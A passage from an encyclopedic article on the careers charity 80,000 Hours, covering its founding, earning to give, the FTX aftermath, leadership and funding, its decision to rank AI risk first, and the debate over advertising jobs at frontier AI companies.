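# 80,000 Hours and its advice on careers in AI risk

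## What 80,000 Hours is and who runs it

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that studies which careers do the most good and gives free advice on them. Its name refers to the length of a working life at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Benjamin Todd, who studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, and William MacAskill, a philosopher there, founded it in 2011. It now ranks the risks of advanced AI as the world's most pressing problem, and since 2025 it has focused its proactive effort on them.

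According to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*, Todd ran the project while it grew from a lecture into a student society and then into an organisation with staff. It was called High Impact Careers for the first year or so, according to the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists. In *The history of 80,000 Hours*, an interview, Todd remembered the first office as an open balcony above an Oxford college dining hall, where some 200 people ate at every lunch and dinner. A later office was a tiny room behind an estate agent, and an early donor who visited asked whether it was legal.

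### The idea and its vocabulary

In its strategy of May 2026, 80,000 Hours explains why it thinks career advice is worth a charity's time. It argues that lots of people want to do good and spend a huge part of their lives at work, and that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, yet existing advice rarely compares them in this way. Advice that does should therefore move people towards the bigger problems, and hardly anyone else offers it. The argument depends most on the claim that careers differ so much. If well-meant careers all did about equal good, an adviser could add little beyond helping people find work that suits them.

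The organisation also assumes that impact is often "heavy-tailed" in the areas that matter most, meaning that a few people account for a large share of the good done. So it aims its advice at English-speaking students and professionals, typically between 18 and 45, whom it considers unusually able and unusually open to weighing up how much good they could do.

This way of thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of that movement, though it says it acts on its own views and has a much wider audience. It also calls itself cause-neutral, meaning that it chooses problems by how much good it expects work on them to do, with no prior commitment to any one problem. A cause-neutral organisation can still end up with a narrow focus if one problem ranks far above the rest. 80,000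 Hours compares problems by their importance, tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them).

80,000 Hours also relies on moral premises when it chooses problems. It counts the wellbeing of all beings wherever and whenever they live, including animals and possibly future digital minds, and holds that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things anyone can do. Someone who rejects those premises could apply the same three tests and get a different list of problems.

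The advice often uses the terms "career capital" and "AGI". Career capital means the skills, contacts and credentials that let a person do more good later. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work about as well as people or better.

Six programmes do the work:

- The website and book introduce readers to problems, career paths and ways of choosing between them.
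- The podcast team produces long interviews, essays and explainers, now mainly on AI.
- The video team makes documentary-style films about AI risk for a YouTube channel, AI in Context.
- Advisers talk one-to-one with people who are planning a move and introduce them to specialists. 80,000 Hours now also offers an AI career advisor, which anyone can use without applying.
- The job board lists vacancies that staff think will do good directly or build career capital.
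- Headhunters send employers lists of candidates. As De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, explained in August 2026, an AI system draws up a first list from a database of more than 16,000 people and a human headhunter refines it.

### Earning to give

In its early years the organisation was best known for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The idea is older than effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* lists precedents including John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who told his followers to gain, save and give all they could, and Friedrich Engels, who worked in textile management to support Karl Marx.

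An argument about replaceability made the idea attractive. If a graduate turns down a job at a charity, another applicant will probably take it and do most of the same good, so the graduate would have added only the difference between the two of them. But if a graduate takes a job in a bank and gives away half the salary, the next candidate would probably not have done the same, so on this reasoning nearly all of the giving is additional.

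80,000 Hours later decided that it had pushed this too far. In *Our mistakes*, a public list of errors that it maintained until early 2023, it conceded that it had presented "an overly simple view of replaceability" and worried that some people had turned down jobs at high-impact organisations that they should have accepted. Some of its early content had also suggested that a harmful job might be acceptable for its indirect benefits. The organisation rejected that view in the list and admitted that it had not vigorously corrected the misconception once it spread. At a 2014 effective altruism conference in San Francisco, staff found that many attendees, supposedly the people who knew the organisation best, saw it mainly as an advocate of earning to give.

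80,000 Hours tried to correct the impression in 2015 by asking its own team what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The median answer was 15%. In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, Hurford suggested something closer to 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%, because each person employed at an effective altruist organisation created room for so much donated money. Hurford expressed little confidence in the figure. The organisation kept moving away from earning to give and towards research, advocacy and policy work, though in November 2026 its website still listed earning to give under "other top paths".

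The advice on career capital caused similar confusion. By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours had noticed that engaged readers were going into consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups to build general-purpose skills. It thought these were rarely the best first jobs for people who cared about its top problems, and that most such readers should enter a priority field directly or go to graduate school. It called this a misunderstanding, but readers had good grounds for it, since one of its own pages ranked consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top. A year later the old article was still up because staff hadn't had time to rewrite it. Anyone who took the advice in those years may have been following a view the organisation no longer held.

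### FTX and the rewriting of the advice

The most prominent person to earn to give was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. 80,000 Hours had presented him on its website as a positive example and interviewed him on its podcast. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. By the end of that month, 80,000 Hours had removed its links to his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, as it noted in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022). US prosecutors later indicted Bankman-Fried.

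80,000 Hours had little financial exposure to Bankman-Fried. Its *Our donors* lists him as giving between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017, and his trading firm, Alameda Research, as giving between £50,000 and £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. Together, these gifts were at most about 1% of what the organisation had raised by January 2026. The damage was to its reputation and its confidence in its own advice.

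In May 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) listed the changes it had made. Its article on earning to give now used Bankman-Fried as a warning and discussed how very ambitious money-making can corrupt people or do harm. Elsewhere it added advice on avoiding accidental harm, told readers to limit a plan's downsides before pursuing its upsides, and put more weight on character and on not doing things that seem plainly wrong for the sake of a greater good. It toned down the language of maximising, replacing "the most good" with "more good". It pressed people a little less to get involved in the effective altruism community and began to vet the people it featured more carefully. It also removed founding new projects from its list of priority paths, partly because so much funding had been lost with FTX.

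These are changes of emphasis. The organisation said it stood by the vast majority of its advice, and it did not abandon earning to give. It thought Bankman-Fried's willingness to maximise without restraint had plausibly contributed to the collapse, but its staff did not fully agree on what followed from this. The revisions also dealt with how individuals should think and behave, because the site is for personal career choice. 80,000 Hours said it supported better governance across the movement, but left that task mostly to others.

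The second edition of its career guide, in 2023, included the new warnings and substantially changed the recommendations on career capital. Penguin Random House published a further edition, written by Todd, in May 2026 as *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career that Does Good*. It has two new chapters on AI, which 80,000 Hours announced in its *Half-year update* that spring. They cover AI's effects on the job market and the case for treating AI as the most pressing issue.

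### Four chief executives in twenty months

Todd led the organisation for its first ten years. In May 2022, he became president and Howie Lempel, his chief of staff, took over as chief executive (80,000 Hours, 2022). Todd said he had become less excited about overseeing day-to-day operations and had asked the board to look into it.

Lempel had been in the job for about half a year when FTX collapsed. He then left to become interim head of the UK arm of Effective Ventures, the parent body of 80,000 Hours. Brenton Mayer, a former doctor who had joined in 2017, ran 80,000 Hours as interim chief executive from late 2022. Lempel decided in October 2023 not to come back. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the long interim period had made it harder to draw up ambitious plans and had left staff uncertain.

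The search for a successor ended in January 2024 with the selection of Niel Bowerman. He has a doctorate in physics from Oxford, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had been assistant director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, described the selection in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* (2024). He sat on the committee with MacAskill, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Simran Dhaliwal and Max Daniel. They considered three internal candidates and dozens from outside, using work tests, staff surveys and the candidates' accounts of their biggest mistakes. Bowerman was still chief executive in late November 2026, with Todd as president and Mayer as director of special projects.

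### Leaving Effective Ventures

Until 2025, 80,000 Hours was a project of Effective Ventures rather than a separate legal entity. Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the US, also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Because the projects shared a parent, none had to run its own legal and financial administration, but trouble in one part of the group could affect all the others.

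80,000 Hours decided in December 2023 to leave Effective Ventures. *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* gave the reasons: a governing structure that fitted its purpose, operations designed around its own staff, and less exposure to financial, legal and reputational risk from other bodies. It did not list FTX as a reason, and the organisation had considered leaving at various points over the previous three years. Effective Ventures had by then announced that all its other projects would also become separate entities.

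The split took effect on 1 April 2025 and produced two UK bodies. 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit company, runs the programmes and operations, while 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property (80,000 Hours, 2025). Each has its own board, and only Anna Weldon sits on both. The company's other directors are Konstantin Sietzy of the UK's AI Security Institute; Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute; Emma Abele, former chief executive of the AI evaluator METR; and Alex Lawsen, who once managed advising at 80,000 Hours.

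### Staff and money

80,000 Hours was tiny for years. In 2012, the first year covered by its *Financial accounts*, it spent about $60,000 and had less than one full-time post. The money figures in the table come from those accounts, and the staff figures, which include contractors, come from the review of 2023 to mid-2025.

| Year | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Spending | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
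| 2020 | 14.7 | $3.15M | $5.21M |
| 2021 | 16.1 | $3.41M | $1.21M |
| 2022 | 24.1 | $6.66M | $4.72M |
| 2023 | 34.0 | $9.06M | $17.80M |
| 2024 | 36.8 | $10.38M | $12.74M |

Income varies widely because large grants arrive only in some years. In 2024, the organisation spent $4.69 million on staff and $2.83 million on marketing. The 2025 budget was $10.43 million, almost the same as total spending in 2024, though during 2025 the organisation decided to cut marketing to about $1 million a year.

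Since then it has grown quickly. It reached 50 staff in early 2026, not counting contractors, and its website listed about 65 by late November. In 2024 a full-time post cost about $150,000 on average. At that rate 65 people would cost nearly $10 million a year, close to what the whole organisation spent in 2024. A commenter on a May 2026 hiring notice, which Arden Koehler coordinated, asked why such a central organisation had only 50 staff after 15 years. 80,000 Hours replied that it had held too firmly to hiring slowly, that the changes of chief executive had made recruitment harder, and that not growing sooner was probably a mistake.

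The largest funder of this growth is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million from all donors by January 2026. It lists Coefficient Giving's contribution only as "over £20 million", so the exact share is unknown, but it is at least 44%. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million.

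The share in recent years looks higher than that minimum. Open Philanthropy had already given 80% of the sum 80,000 Hours was seeking for its general budget for the year to mid-2025, and 80,000 Hours said it wanted a wider range of donors. That budget excluded paid marketing, for which Open Philanthropy made separate grants of $2.4 million in October 2023 and $2.7 million for 2025. The funder also has links to the board. Lawsen works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, and Weldon used to be its director of internal operations.

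## Why it puts AI first, and the case against narrowing to it

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person could do by working on them. Nobody can observe that figure, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three quantities that people can estimate. Coefficient Giving created the method, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

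### How the ranking works

Scale, or importance, is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability, or tractability, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they put into it. Neglectedness depends on how many people are already at work: the fewer there are, the bigger the proportional increase when one more joins. Written as ratios, as in the critical essay *Against neglectedness*, the three multiply like this:

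> (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

Each middle term appears once above a division sign and once below it, so it cancels. What remains is the quantity 80,000 Hours wanted in the first place. Here is the sum for two made-up problems, with invented numbers throughout:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
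|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained per 1% of the problem solved | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| People already working on it | 200 | 10,000 |
| Increase in resources from one more person | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Healthy years gained per extra person | 250 | 10 |

Problem B is ten times bigger than problem A, but progress on A is five times easier and A is fifty times more neglected. An extra person therefore does 25 times as much good working on A.

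Real problems differ so much that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. It can then add scores instead of multiplying them. On that scale, problem A would lead by about 2.8 points.

This simple arithmetic relies on uncertain inputs. 80,000 Hours calls solvability the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future. It also warns that anyone could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it more narrowly or broadly ("malaria" will beat "global health"). To compare different kinds of benefit when scoring scale, the published table treats a 0.01% cut in the risk of extinction as equal to saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours describes such trade-offs as its own judgement calls, which it doesn't fully explain, and says the table is partly out of date.

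80,000 Hours' current problem list ranks problems but doesn't score them. According to the forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, the organisation checks its rankings by regularly surveying experts and advisers "who share our values". Such a survey is better at catching factual errors than errors in those shared values.

### First place since 2016

80,000 Hours was already concerned with AI before ranking it first. In its review of 2016, it recalled that a year earlier it had seen technical AI safety research as one of the most pressing talent gaps (80,000 Hours, 2016). In April 2016 it announced a full profile of the problem in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), which put total funding for the research at well under $10 million a year.

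That announcement gave no rank, but 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) dates the organisation's first-place ranking of AI to 2016. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* agrees, and adds that the organisation then considered AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, its lowest-rated area. That multiple should be read with some caution, because 80,000 Hours later rewrote its scoring and replaced a qualitative mark for solvability with the doubling test.

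In an early profile, Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people working directly on the problem. 80,000 Hours put the number at "a few thousand" in its May 2026 strategy, and its 2026 career guide gives about 1,000 for alignment and control, meaning work to make AI systems pursue the intended goals and stay under human direction. On the organisation's scoring table, going from 100 workers to 1,000 lowers a problem's neglectedness score by two points, equivalent to a factor of ten. The case for AI therefore depends more on scale and solvability than it did in 2016. This is partly offset because 80,000 Hours has divided the problem into parts, some of them still very neglected. It says only a handful of people work on AI-enabled power grabs.

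In September 2026, the website listed seven core problems, in this order, in the menu of 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*:

1. Loss of control, in which powerful AI systems pursue aims at odds with human interests.
2. Extreme power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to seize power and keep it.
3. Engineered pandemics.
4. Great power conflict, which has included nuclear weapons since 2025.
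5. Factory farming.
6. Global health.
7. Climate change.

The full list in March 2026 also included wild animal suffering, just after factory farming. A separate group of "emerging priorities" covers more speculative problems, such as the moral status of digital minds, the gradual loss of human influence to AI, and the governance of space.

### The argument for AI

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of the career guide, describes how the founders arrived at their current priorities. They started with global poverty, where they thought a career could do about 100 times as much good as work on social issues in a rich country. They then moved on to factory farming, which affects far more individuals and receives far less money, and later to future generations, who can't vote or buy anything.

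The chapter compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but vastly worse if everyone who might have lived afterwards counts too. The chapter assumes one generation per century and 100 million habitable years, which gives a million future generations. On this reasoning, preventing extinction outweighs nearly anything else in scale, and the remaining question is which threats could cause it. 80,000 Hours thinks AI might end civilisation, while climate change will do enormous damage but is unlikely to end it.

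In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours gives the case for AI in five steps:

1. AI is progressing rapidly, and systems that can do the most economically valuable intellectual work will probably exist by 2040, perhaps much sooner.
2. Such systems could transform the world before people are ready, by making coups easier, helping to design extremely powerful weapons, or pursuing goals of their own.
3. The result could be human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.
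4. Only a few thousand people work on this, against millions on conventional social issues.
5. Laws, norms and institutions for AI are still forming, so people can influence them now.

Steps one to three are about scale, step four is about neglectedness, and step five is about solvability. The argument depends most on step five, which has the least support. Unsettled rules give people a chance to shape the outcome, but it doesn't follow that a typical extra person will shape it for the better.

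The five steps depend on the organisation's moral premises, above all that future generations matter almost as much as people alive today. It also holds that a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than a modest benefit that is certain. 80,000 Hours says that it doesn't take such calculations of expected value literally, and that it avoids breaking common-sense moral rules to maximise it.

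### The 2025 refocus

For nine years 80,000 Hours ranked AI first but also wrote about many other topics. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people make AGI go well. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gave three reasons: AGI could come much sooner than most of the organisation's staff had expected five years earlier, there was only a short time to influence the rules, and it could help more people use that time.

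80,000 Hours kept its old articles and podcast episodes online, though it might promote them less. Its job board still listed work outside AI, with a higher bar for inclusion, and it still published the career guide. It mostly stopped producing new material on topics unrelated to AI and began judging new projects by how much they would "help make AI go better", which can include work on biological or nuclear risks that AI makes worse.

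The podcast had covered a wide range of topics, so it changed more than the advising service, which already gave priority to people interested in AI. Adding a global health vacancy to the job board took little work, but each article on global health took writers away from AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its decision would leave other causes more neglected, called it a bet that might fail, and invited others to start careers services for the areas it was leaving.

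### How soon it expects AGI

80,000 Hours gives different dates for AGI in different documents. The forum version of its announcement called AGI "by 2030" plausible. The website version said the same until January 2026 and now says "within the next decade". A footnote explains that the organisation thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2030–35 than before 2030, but gives each period a probability of less than half. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reprinted the organisation's problem list in January, when it said AGI might arrive "as soon as 2030". 80,000 Hours had removed that phrase from the list by March. The strategy says "likely by 2040", which is deliberately conservative so that the document will not go out of date quickly.

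These statements don't contradict each other, since an event can be plausible by 2030 and likely by 2040. But in early 2026 the first date moved later, and the podcast's estimates then moved earlier. In January, Wiblin said fully automated AI research would shock him in 2027 and begin to feel plausible in 2029 or 2030. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he explained that by July he had moved everything about a year earlier, which made 2028 plausible. His reasons included useful AI agents arriving earlier than he expected, AI companies' explosive revenue growth, and Anthropic's report that AI was speeding up its own research.

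Wiblin contrasted this with messy real-world work. An AI managing a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and handled Swedish bureaucracy. But it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

Wiblin still thought the mid-2030s were possible and named four unknowns that separate optimists from sceptics. Nobody knows how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself unaided, or whether current training methods miss some crucial ability. It is also unclear how much training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, improves performance on other tasks. And if AI takes over AI research, a shortage of computing power might keep progress from speeding up much.

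### The job board follows

In July 2026 the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board went further than the refocus had and stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* attributed this to the year's AI progress. The manager now thought that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was quite plausible within five years and relatively unlikely to go well by default, and that a plateau in AI capabilities was very unlikely. The manager therefore expected experienced people to do more good, on average, in roles connected to transformative AI.

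Junior roles in all three areas stayed, under slightly wider criteria, because they build career capital. The manager openly hopes that people who take these roles will later work on AI, though the charities advertising them may not intend that. Roles in biosecurity, nuclear security, effective altruism and macrostrategy (research on humanity's largest strategic questions) were unaffected.

The job board's manager expected to lose few users. Since the 2025 refocus, roughly 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on AI-relevant roles, 8% only or mostly on other roles, and 4% on an even mix. The figures cover only people who still used the board after it had raised its bar for other causes, so they are weak evidence of what altruistic job-seekers in general want. They suggest the change affected a small share of existing users.

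The manager also conceded that "we could be wrong", pointed to Marcus Davis's arguments for humility, and made links to three other job boards more prominent: the EA Opportunity Board, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

### Objections to the narrowing

Some effective altruists think 80,000 Hours has stopped asking how to do the most good, the question their movement began with. The organisation's own statements give this charge some support. It no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI, and it expects its views on them to go out of date. In June 2025, it removed global priorities research, the field that compares causes, from its problem list, though it said this was for clarity and that it still valued the work. A cause-neutral organisation should change its focus if another problem becomes more pressing than AI, but one that studies only AI could easily fail to notice.

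Staff have replied that every organisation has to choose a way of doing good and concentrate on it, and that they still argue about priorities. Bowerman, the chief executive, spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, such as coups, catastrophic misalignment and the welfare of digital minds. The job board still lists macrostrategy and effective altruism roles so that someone keeps asking where people can do the most good. This is a fair reply about choices within AI, but 80,000 Hours now depends largely on other people's research to compare AI with everything else.

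Davis, who runs the research organisation Rethink Priorities, doubts that anyone can make that comparison with confidence. *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025) points out that choosing between malaria nets and pandemic prevention means taking sides on how to value future people, how to act under risk, and which ethical theory to follow. Philosophers have argued over such questions for decades, and nearly every position has implications that most people find hard to accept. Davis compares this to a scientific field with ten rival theories and no prospect of a decisive experiment, where an outsider shouldn't be more than 50% confident in any of them.

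Someone unsure which moral theory is right also needs a rule for combining them. Davis tried several rules with Rethink Priorities' software, keeping the moral and factual beliefs fixed. Depending on the rule, at least 75% of the resources could go to any one of global health, animal welfare, or preventing global catastrophes. With one method, adding a single pest-management project to the original nine projects changed the results substantially. Slight risk aversion tended to favour global health and animal welfare. Davis takes these results as a reason to spread effort across causes, but leaves a full defence of that conclusion for later.

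One good reply to the call for diversification is that someone who wants society as a whole to have a balanced portfolio may do best by putting all their effort into whatever society neglects most, as *The train to crazy town* argues. 80,000 Hours reasons in much the same way on its problem list. It looks for the largest gaps in the world's allocation of effort, and says the list would have to be totally different if everyone followed it. But this reply doesn't answer Davis's complaint about confidence, because a person can have good reason to specialise without having good reason to believe they have chosen the best problem.

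Other critics think the danger itself is exaggerated. Wiblin's early profile put the chance of a serious AI-caused catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, objected that the organisation had neither cited nor explained the 10% figure, and that money spent on a speculative disaster could have gone to fighting tuberculosis, which kills people every minute. 80,000 Hours compared its position to buying fire insurance, which makes sense even when a fire isn't certain. That explains why certainty isn't needed, but it doesn't supply a source for the estimate, and a sensible buyer of insurance still wants to know roughly how often houses burn. Insurers can work that out from records of past fires, but no comparable record exists for human extinction by AI.

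### What divides the two sides

Much of the case for putting AI first depends on timelines. If AGI is decades away, influencing its rules is less urgent, and the case for giving up research on everything else is weaker. Some supporters of other causes therefore asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to a condition for reversing course, such as AI investment falling below a stated sum or models failing a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation said it would identify warning signs and keep a fairly high threshold for changing direction, but the announcement set no figure or date. AI progress in 2026 would hardly have met such a condition. Still, 80,000 Hours lengthened its published timeline early that year without changing strategy, so outsiders cannot tell how much longer the timeline would have to become before the strategy changed.

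The job board's manager accepts that work outside AI remains much more tractable, but thinks AI's urgency and importance outweigh this. Politics has since made it harder to judge how much less tractable AI work is. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that senior US officials denounced effective altruism in September 2026 over its warnings about AI. 80,000 Hours encourages people to go into AI policy, so its ties to the movement could make their work in Washington harder. But the same article cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which suggests that the public is open to regulation.

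If AGI is close, the ranking depends less on the weight given to future people than the guide implies. 80,000 Hours thinks that someone who cared only about humans alive today, but expected transformative AGI as soon as 2030, could plausibly still put AI and biological risks on top, because those risks threaten people now living. If that person also didn't expect AGI soon, didn't focus on catastrophes, and was less willing to back uncertain work, global health might come first, or share the top with factory farming if they also counted animals. The philosopher David Thorstad questions a different part of the long-term case. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, he discusses how assumptions about future population can lead people to overestimate what is at stake. The guide's figure of a million generations is one such assumption.

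People who agree about all of this can still disagree about the value of a general careers adviser. A commenter on the forum announcement, whom staff addressed as Rocky, was excited by the AI work but wanted it done under a new name, with at least a lean version of the old service continuing as 80,000 Hours. Rocky argued that a newer group would find it hard to replace thirteen years of refinement, search rankings and trust, and that the old service could help people who weren't ready to accept one particular view of the world. Rocky also thought short timelines strengthened the case, because if transformative AI was five years away, nuclear and pandemic specialists needed to be doing their best work already, whether or not they believed it was coming.

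A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate AI website and might still build one. But the immediate decision was how to use its existing staff and site, and the site didn't convey how urgent the team thought AI was. The guide and older articles would still serve sceptics. That will help a reader choosing a first direction more than a mid-career vaccine specialist, who needs current vacancies and advice and must now get them from Probably Good and other smaller services.

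## Should it advertise jobs at AI companies?

80,000 Hours thinks advanced AI could end civilisation, and its job board advertises work at the companies building it. In November 2026, the board's employer directory listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No other single employer with a stated count had more than 17. The entries for all three AI companies are labelled "AI safety, policy & security roles only", which excludes jobs that make AI systems more powerful (capabilities roles). The directory has no entry for xAI or Meta, though it may not cover every employer on the board.

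"Policy" is the vaguest word in that label, since a policy job can mean writing the rules a company follows before it releases a model or lobbying a government over how to regulate that company.

80,000 Hours also warns applicants on the board. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, published the wording for OpenAI in August 2024, in the comments on Raemon's EA Forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024). In the warning, 80,000 Hours said that it posts specific OpenAI roles that may be high impact and doesn't necessarily recommend other roles there. It also mentioned concerns about the company's "HR practices" and linked to an article on the harm a job at such a company can do.

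### What the article advises

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), an article by 80,000 Hours, covers jobs at the companies that build the most capable models. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated", but 80,000 Hours thinks such a job is the most useful one some readers could take. It favours technical safety research, some governance work, designing policies for how a company releases its models, and information security. People who do this work inside a company get stronger models, more computing power and easier access to the staff whose decisions they want to improve.

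80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid most other jobs at AI companies, including sales, communications, fundraising and operations, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. Most jobs at these companies bring transformative AI closer, which leaves less time to make it safe. Building larger models probably speeds up its arrival the most, while fine-tuning finished models and creating applications do so less.

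Safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made models both easier to control and more useful, and it arguably accelerated the field. Slowing development could also leave the world less time to adapt to a later breakthrough, because developers could scale it up very quickly if computing power had kept growing in the meantime.

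80,000 Hours advises anyone who joins an AI company to keep friends outside it, notice if their role changes, and stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. It last rewrote the article substantially in August 2024, and the section on OpenAI ends with a legal struggle that ran into 2025. An applicant who follows the link in late 2026 will find nothing about that year's events.

### How the policy changed

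The board used to list a wider range of jobs at these companies. In May 2023 a forum user called Remmelt emailed staff to object that it listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. Remmelt argued that OpenAI's push for scale had led Google and others to compete with it, and that nobody warned applicants about this. Some of the jobs also looked to Remmelt like policy lobbying or engineering support. Remmelt made the email public in early 2024 in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*.

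Remmelt says staff removed one listing, defended the rest by pointing to their articles, and then mostly stopped replying. After the public post, they removed another listing and pointed to the articles again.

The earlier version of 80,000 Hours' advice, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, counted the companies among the best places to gain career capital in AI. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote it, said in February 2024 that jobs there could be the best step for some readers, even in non-safety roles, and that this was the core reason 80,000 Hours listed them.

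80,000 Hours changed its position because of events at OpenAI that spring. Several senior members of the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. The company had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly didn't provide it. It also emerged that OpenAI had threatened to take equity from departing staff unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed.

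80,000 Hours decided in May to rewrite its article because it had become more concerned about working at these companies (Koehler, 2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*). The summary had said that "many" roles had high potential for reducing risk, and the rewrite changed this to "some".

On 3 July 2024, Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board. Barnes replied within two hours, agreeing that OpenAI had been manipulative and admitting a loss of confidence that it would prioritise safety. But Barnes said that a listing doesn't endorse the employer, and that since the spring 80,000 Hours had listed only information security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI. Barnes reworded the warning two days later and again in August, when Barnes changed "considerations" about working at a frontier company to "concerns about doing harm" for all three companies.

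Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, renewed the complaint on the forum in 2025. He reported seeing dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including capabilities and lobbying work, and suspected that even the safety jobs were for public relations. Barnes asked which ones were capabilities roles, since the job board's policy was not to post such roles at frontier companies.

### Three positions

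Supporters of the current policy judge a role separately from the company offering it. They argue that even if OpenAI is reckless, the world is better off if nobody steals its models, so a security engineer there does good. Barnes thinks safety researchers can also do important work while they "play second fiddle" to capabilities teams. Jeff Kaufman, another participant in the discussion, proposed that the board list a job if it could plausibly be among the best opportunities for the right person, given some reasonable set of values and beliefs. By that standard, leaving out a valuable job because its employer behaves badly would only make the job harder to fill.

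Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested splitting the job board. One section would contain only organisations that 80,000 Hours is happy to endorse, where new employees can simply help their employer succeed. Another, preferably under a different brand, would list any role that might do good, including jobs where employees should avoid adopting their employer's aims.

Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wanted much blunter warnings. His draft compared taking a job at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does, and advised against every role there outside safety and security. He thought 80,000 Hours acts as a rating agency, which fails at its main task if it can't give bad ratings, and that people had already suffered from trusting what effective altruists said about Bankman-Fried. Cotton-Barratt largely agreed with the comparison to a rating agency but worried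 that OpenAI might turn hostile to applicants who came through a job board that described it as Habryka's draft did.

Miller doesn't want 80,000 Hours to list any jobs at AI companies. In a reply to Raemon, Miller argued that a decade of trying to influence the companies from inside had failed and that regulation would probably come too slowly. Miller thought the remaining option was to make work in the industry morally embarrassing, so that the industry would lose funding and talent, and argued that effective altruists can't credibly do that while sending it recruits.

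*Several promising software engineers have asked me* adds a technical argument against joining. No company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, the companies spend most of their resources on making such AI work at all, and one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. A researcher who did make an important discovery might be bound by an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

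Raemon took a milder view than Miller, wanting to stay on diplomatic terms with OpenAI and leave it a way back. Raemon would still have removed even the company's security jobs, but admitted to having no decisive argument for that. Raemon would have reassessed if Sam Altman had genuinely left as chief executive, but would have given little weight to an apology from him.

### Whether a listing changes who gets the job

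JackM, a commenter, defended the listings by arguing that OpenAI will fill its vacancies anyway, so it's better if the person hired cares about safety. 80,000 Hours rejects a similar argument when people use it to excuse harmful work. Someone who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the runner-up, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent. An extra applicant can therefore increase the amount of work done, whether that work is helpful or harmful.

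The value of a listing depends on two quantities:

> chance that the listing changes who is hired × (good done by the new hire − good the other candidate would have done)

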